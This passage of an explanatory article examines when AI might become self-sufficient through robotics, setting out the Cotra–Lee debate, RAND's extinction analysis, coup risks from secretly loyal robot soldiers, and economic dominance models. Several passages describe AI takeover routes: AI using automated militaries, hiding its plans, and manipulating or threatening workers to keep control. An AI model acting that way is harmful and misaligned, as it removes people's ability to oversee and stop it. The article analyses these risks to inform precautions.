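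The machines would first have to keep the power on and repair whatever broke. With more efficient software, they could run some extra copies of the AI on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Whenever a material ran short, they would have to find a substitute.

An AI with the skills to do all this still wouldn't be self-sufficient unless it already had the machines. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the grid might fail before the AI could build enough robots to take over. Cotra doubts that the gap between AI being able to do this work and actually doing it will last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own work. She also expects a confusing period in which a few people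 still do odd jobs across the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

She has since described three levels of automation in Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", machines can keep an industry going without people, however badly. At "parity", taking away the machines would slow the industry more than taking away the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

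Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes everything from mines to power stations, would reach these milestones later, and she thinks progress would then depend mostly on making enough robots and installing AI in enough places. AI would be barely self-sufficient once production reached adequacy. By the time production reached supremacy, she expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, which AI systems could easily use to take over.

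### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's forecast draws on years of reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now much bigger, but its robots are still uncommon, and he suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. He expects that going from the first humanoid robot as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

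Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing humanoids useful almost at once, and factories are already producing more of them. Lee answers that no robot hand comes close to a human one in touch or fine control. The evidence so far partly supports both. People do skilled work with today's robots by remote control, which suggests that better AI would make the robots much more useful, but AI-controlled robots still fail at jobs that depend on feel, such as inserting a plug.

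Lee's concern about repairs is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and break down within days. If an automated economy had a million robots, and each needed two hours of human repair work a week, it would need 50,000 full-time repairers. If each robot needed only two hours a year, about 1,000 would be enough. Robots could eventually repair one another, but the repair robots would break down too.

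Lee also wonders whether steel and plastic can ever match biology. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra suggests that AI far more intelligent than people might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out, which is one reason she thinks an early date is possible. Lee accepts that AI would probably find a solution eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

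### Scattered jobs and unwritten knowledge

For most jobs, companies can already buy a simple robot that does 90% of the work if a person carries the parts to it. Lee expects companies to keep improving these robots until they do 95% to 99% of the work, with people doing the rest. Some of that remaining work is at the top of a telephone pole or in a crawl space, and if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine.

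Even a little scattered work can occupy a lot of people. If 10,000 remote sites each need a person for five minutes a day, the total is about 830 hours, or a day's work for around 100 people. But if the sites are too far apart to travel between, covering them takes 10,000 people. Cotra thinks a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might be enough to sustain AI. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions.

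They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular technicians know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those technicians' work because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

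Trial and error would work only if the power and spare parts lasted long enough. Training AI in advance avoids that problem, but companies have less reason to do it for obscure suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of minor components that chipmaking relies on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history together. Her forecast therefore depends on robots transferring skills between very different jobs, and so far there are only early signs of that.

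### What would change their minds

Both named developments over the next two or three years that would affect their forecasts.

| Development | Who named it | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands improve steadily and humanoid production keeps growing | Cotra | Her ten-year forecast is on track |
| General-purpose robot control makes no progress | Cotra | The robot route will take longer |
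| Robots of any kind take over more tasks in chip factories and power stations | Cotra | Her forecast is on track |
| Cheap, reliable humanoids multiply, even with poor hands | Lee | Self-sufficient AI could come fairly soon |
| Specialised robots improve quickly but few companies make humanoids | Lee | People will keep an essential role |

Some evidence from 2026 favours Cotra. Robot control has improved quickly and humanoid shipments have multiplied, but few of those robots do production work yet. Lee would also want to know how often they break down and what repairs cost, but independent figures on both are scarce.

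Cotra most wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people it still needs. Researchers could start now by recording which jobs people and robots do at a chipmaker such as TSMC, then repeat the count each year. Unlike robot sales figures, these counts would show how much people could still disrupt AI production by withholding their labour.

### People as the hands of an AI

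An AI wouldn't have to wait for robots if enough people did what it told them. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from an earpiece, a decade or more before robots could replace them. The industrial explosion Forethought describes would begin with people following AI instructions voluntarily. With good enough instructions, an unskilled worker could also replace some specialists, so the AI would depend less on any particular person.

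Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with such a society. While it needed tens of millions of them, mass refusal could bring it down. The danger grows as fewer people are needed. Cotra argues that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a small group of willing helpers or captives. Robots could therefore remove much of the protection that human labour provides long before they do every job.

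### Disasters that need no robots

An AI, or a person using one, could do terrible harm while AI still depends completely on human workers. A cyberattack could shut down hospitals and water supplies. Someone trying to make a deadly virus might need only a laboratory and advice from an AI.

Killing everyone would be much harder. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that he and two colleagues examined how an AI might try and concluded that some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could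 also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Capable robots bear most directly on the last, because someone or something would have to keep the AI running and complete the extinction.

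Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI wouldn't need to hurry, because once people lost control of it, they would probably never get it back. On this view, losing control is the decisive step, even if robots arrive only later.

Robots may therefore matter more for whether people can recover from the first disaster than for the disaster itself. While an AI depends on people, they can stop repairing its equipment or shut down its power. Shutting down the power would also harm people, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid, and either step would work only if enough people acted together. Cotra thinks an AI that still needed workers might keep control by manipulating or threatening them. But their labour would still give people some leverage, which they would lose once robots could do the work.

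### Owners, workers and soldiers

Human owners of robots could also gain too much power. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to widen the gap between people who can afford a fleet of them and people who have to rent. Owners would no longer depend on workers, and customers might come to depend on owners for goods that nobody else could produce as cheaply. Competition could limit this if many companies sold similar robots, but not if one company controlled the best model and the factories.

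The military deserves the most caution, because a coup may need only a small force. Forethought notes that plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other units from intervening. It also describes a plausible way for robot soldiers to end up serving one person. During a crisis, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, no one refuses it. Someone at an AI company might also train the robots to be secretly loyal to them, and military tests might not detect it.

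Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that armed forces already used AI-controlled drones to kill, but that fully autonomous robots weren't yet common in combat. Early robot armies would also need many technicians, who could refuse to repair them. Forethought recommends that governments act while armies still depend on people, by buying military AI from several suppliers, testing it for hidden loyalties and never letting one person command enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader could abolish these rules, but that would be harder while soldiers and officials were still human.

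### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also dominate others without attacking them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from the idea that robots let an economy turn output into more labour, so a bigger economy can grow faster. Suppose two groups of countries don't trade with each other, and each group's growth rate is proportional to its output. If the larger group has 60% of world output and initially grows by 6% a year, the smaller group has 40% and initially grows by 4%.

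| Year | Larger group's output | Smaller group's output | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the larger group would still have 60%. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can't hold for long, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming.

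The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI might raise the US share above half, and notes that the US and its allies together already produce more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, and he supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third for a while. A leading country that expected very fast growth might accept that loss.

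Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

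In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such a state could build the most factories even if a rival had the best AI. They suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. That may hold if both countries are at the technological frontier and the larger economy's size reflects faster progress. But larger economies aren't always more advanced. India's economy is several times the size of Switzerland's without being ahead in technology.

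In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated thousands of competitions between a leader in AI and a follower. The leader's advantage faded in only about 20% of runs. Depending on the settings, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on how strongly a lead in AI reinforces itself, which nobody can yet measure. Sytsma drew values for that strength evenly from a mostly positive range, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the start in about five-eighths of runs. Sytsma also assumed that AI can do all human work and that nobody loses control of it.

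A rival's options depended heavily on how the leader pulled ahead. In 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up further AI progress. In the rest, the leader mostly reinvested its income in hardware, which took longer. Sytsma tested moderate restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. These restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs driven by reinvestment, but in only 6% of those with self-improving AI. Hardware in the model means chips and data centres, so these results are only indirect evidence about robots.

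### Whether slow robots leave time to act

Some people hope that physical automation will be slow enough for everyone to notice problems. Forethought expects physical growth to start later than progress in AI software and to be slower at first. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Mines, power stations and robot factories are also hard to hide, so governments could see AI becoming less dependent on human labour while they could still respond.

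That time would help only if people used it. Binder argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that holds back falls behind those that don't. Software could also become far more capable than people while robots were still scarce. Officials deciding how many robots to build would then probably rely on advice from the AI systems they were supposed to keep in check. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions, since a takeover could begin earlier.

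Delaying automation would also delay its benefits. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to fill jobs on farms and in factories as working-age populations shrink, and some robots already help in homes for the elderly. Driverless cars let people with limited mobility travel by themselves. Forethought thinks cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the very rich have now.

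Many of the jobs that Lee expects to need people longest, such as mining, logging and climbing telephone poles, are among the most dangerous. Keeping people in them just to preserve a check on AI would be hard to justify. A country could instead let robots take over mines and care homes early and keep people in charge of chip factories and the power supply to data centres. Market incentives may favour the opposite order. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can.
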